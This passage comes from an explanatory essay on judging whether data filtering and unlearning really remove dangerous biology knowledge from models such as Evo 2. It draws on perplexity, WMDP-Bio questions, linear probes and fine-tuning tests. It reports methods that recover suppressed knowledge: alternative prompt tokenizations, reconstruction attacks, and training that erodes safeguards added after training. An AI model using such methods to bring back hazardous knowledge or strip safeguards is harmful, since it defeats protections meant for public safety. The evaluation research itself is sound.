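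These figures also suggest that viral sequences may simply be harder to predict. Brixi and colleagues compare perplexity between groups of viruses under the same model, so their check can't separate the effect of the exclusion from differences in difficulty. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one also trained on the excluded genomes could separate them, but few developers could afford a second model of this size, and training it would defeat the purpose of the exclusion.

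Most amino acids have more than one three-letter DNA code (leucine has six), so many DNA sequences encode the same protein. The perplexity of one viral genome therefore does not measure how likely a model is to write a different sequence for the same proteins. Brixi and colleagues partly addressed this with other checks. They prompted Evo 2 with parts of viral proteins and compared the amino acids, rather than the nucleotides, in its continuations with the real ones. The results were effectively random. They also found no correlation between Evo 2's likelihoods and laboratory measurements of how well mutated viral proteins work.

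*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, cites the weaker performance on human viruses as evidence that the choice of data shapes what a model can do. The three checks support that claim, but it is harder to tell whether they show that the relevant information is absent from the model.

### Failing to predict a text while knowing its facts

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, but few of those tokens carry the facts an evaluator cares about. The table compares three imaginary models on a 20-token sentence in which one token states the important fact.

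| Model | Bits for the fact | Bits for each other token | Total bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact and the style | 0.5 | 3.0 | 57.5 | 7.3 |
| Knows the style but not the fact | 10.0 | 3.0 | 67.0 | 10.2 |
| Knows the fact but not the style | 0.5 | 3.5 | 67.0 | 10.2 |

The last two models have the same perplexity, although only one of them lacks the fact. A filter that removes scientific papers will make their style less familiar to the model as well as their contents, so some of the increase in perplexity may come from the unfamiliar style rather than from missing dangerous knowledge. Controls from nearby fields, such as Rathi and Radford's biology papers, help to separate these two effects.

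Questions test particular facts more directly than perplexity does. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that uses less dangerous biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, and their strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of the training documents.

A model can answer some of the questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Three existing models got 50% to 55% right when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separated the 405 "shortcut" questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone from the remaining 868. The table shows accuracy in percent.

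| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stronger filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The filtered models still scored about nine points above chance on the remaining questions. But they did no better than chance when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and compared the length-normalized log-probability of each full answer. This test used 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options.

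The marginal gap is unlikely to explain the chance-level result. All four answers to a question tend to contain similar technical terms, so their gaps should be similar. The gap could hide real knowledge only if it were consistently larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

The format is a more serious concern, since full-text scoring can make even a strong model look much weaker than letter scoring does. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models still use multiple-choice tricks that the screening missed, which would instead inflate their scores. They also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to such questions. After extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, a filtered model and the unfiltered one both improved by only about two points. The filtered model does seem to know less,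 but we can't tell from the letter scores whether it has any of the dangerous knowledge.

A model that lacks the knowledge may still be able to use it when someone else supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Their high perplexity on such material is therefore a poor guide to what they could do with a search engine.

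### Information that the usual score misses

Unlearning benchmarks often rely on likelihoods too. In TOFU, a model learns facts about 200 invented authors, and an unlearning method then tries to remove some of those facts. The Forget Quality score compares the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers with those from a model that never learned those facts. Invented names can have a large marginal gap, although comparing right and wrong answers should cancel part of it.

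In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, to tell whether a text belonged to the material the model was supposed to forget. The probe succeeded after every major unlearning method they tested, even where Forget Quality suggested that the method had worked. The more information the original and unlearned models still shared, the more vulnerable the unlearned model was to known attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

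The genome models show a similar pattern. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that Evo 2's hidden layers contain information about the effects of viral mutations, although its likelihoods are almost useless for predicting them. With a linear probe, Evo 2 predicted these effects about as well as a model trained without the exclusion. Its poor likelihood scores accurately describe its output, but they are weak evidence that the information is missing.

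A probe learns from labeled examples, so some of its success may come from those examples rather than from anything the model had learned about the subject. Even a successful probe doesn't show that a user could get the information by asking. Probe results matter most for open models, because anyone can examine their internal states or train them further.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that, across five models and six editing and unlearning techniques, 38.6% of alternative tokenizations of the prompt brought back the suppressed answer. Summing over tokenizations of the output would not reveal this, because the effect depends on how the prompt is tokenized. An evaluator could calculate the exact marginal probability of every answer after the canonically tokenized prompt and still wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

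### Likelihood compared with generated answers

Instead of scoring a fixed text, evaluators can let the model answer questions and grade what it writes. This covers all tokenizations and wordings. Rathi and Radford did this partly because they consider loss a "privileged" measure for their models, since filtering acts directly on the tokens used to compute it. They asked their largest models common medical questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. With token filtering, relevance and coherence fell by a factor of four and correctness by a factor of ten. The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The loss, exam scores and written answers agree, which is much better evidence that the models lack medical knowledge than the loss alone.

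Generated answers may not reveal what a model knows, because the model may refuse to answer or give the right answer too rarely to appear in a small sample. If it answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 100 will contain no correct answer about 90% of the time. A likelihood test can detect such an answer in a single run, even in a model that would normally refuse, but only if the evaluator scores the right wording. Likelihood is therefore better for showing that knowledge is present than for showing that it is absent.

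Another way to check whether knowledge is absent is to see how easily it returns with further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood over ten times as much training on biological threat material as models with safeguards added afterwards. The added safeguards also weakened quickly under training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which can't have taught the models the biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Wei and colleagues found that further training restored some of Evo 2's excluded ability quickly and some only with difficulty, depending on how closely the new data was related to the viruses in the test.
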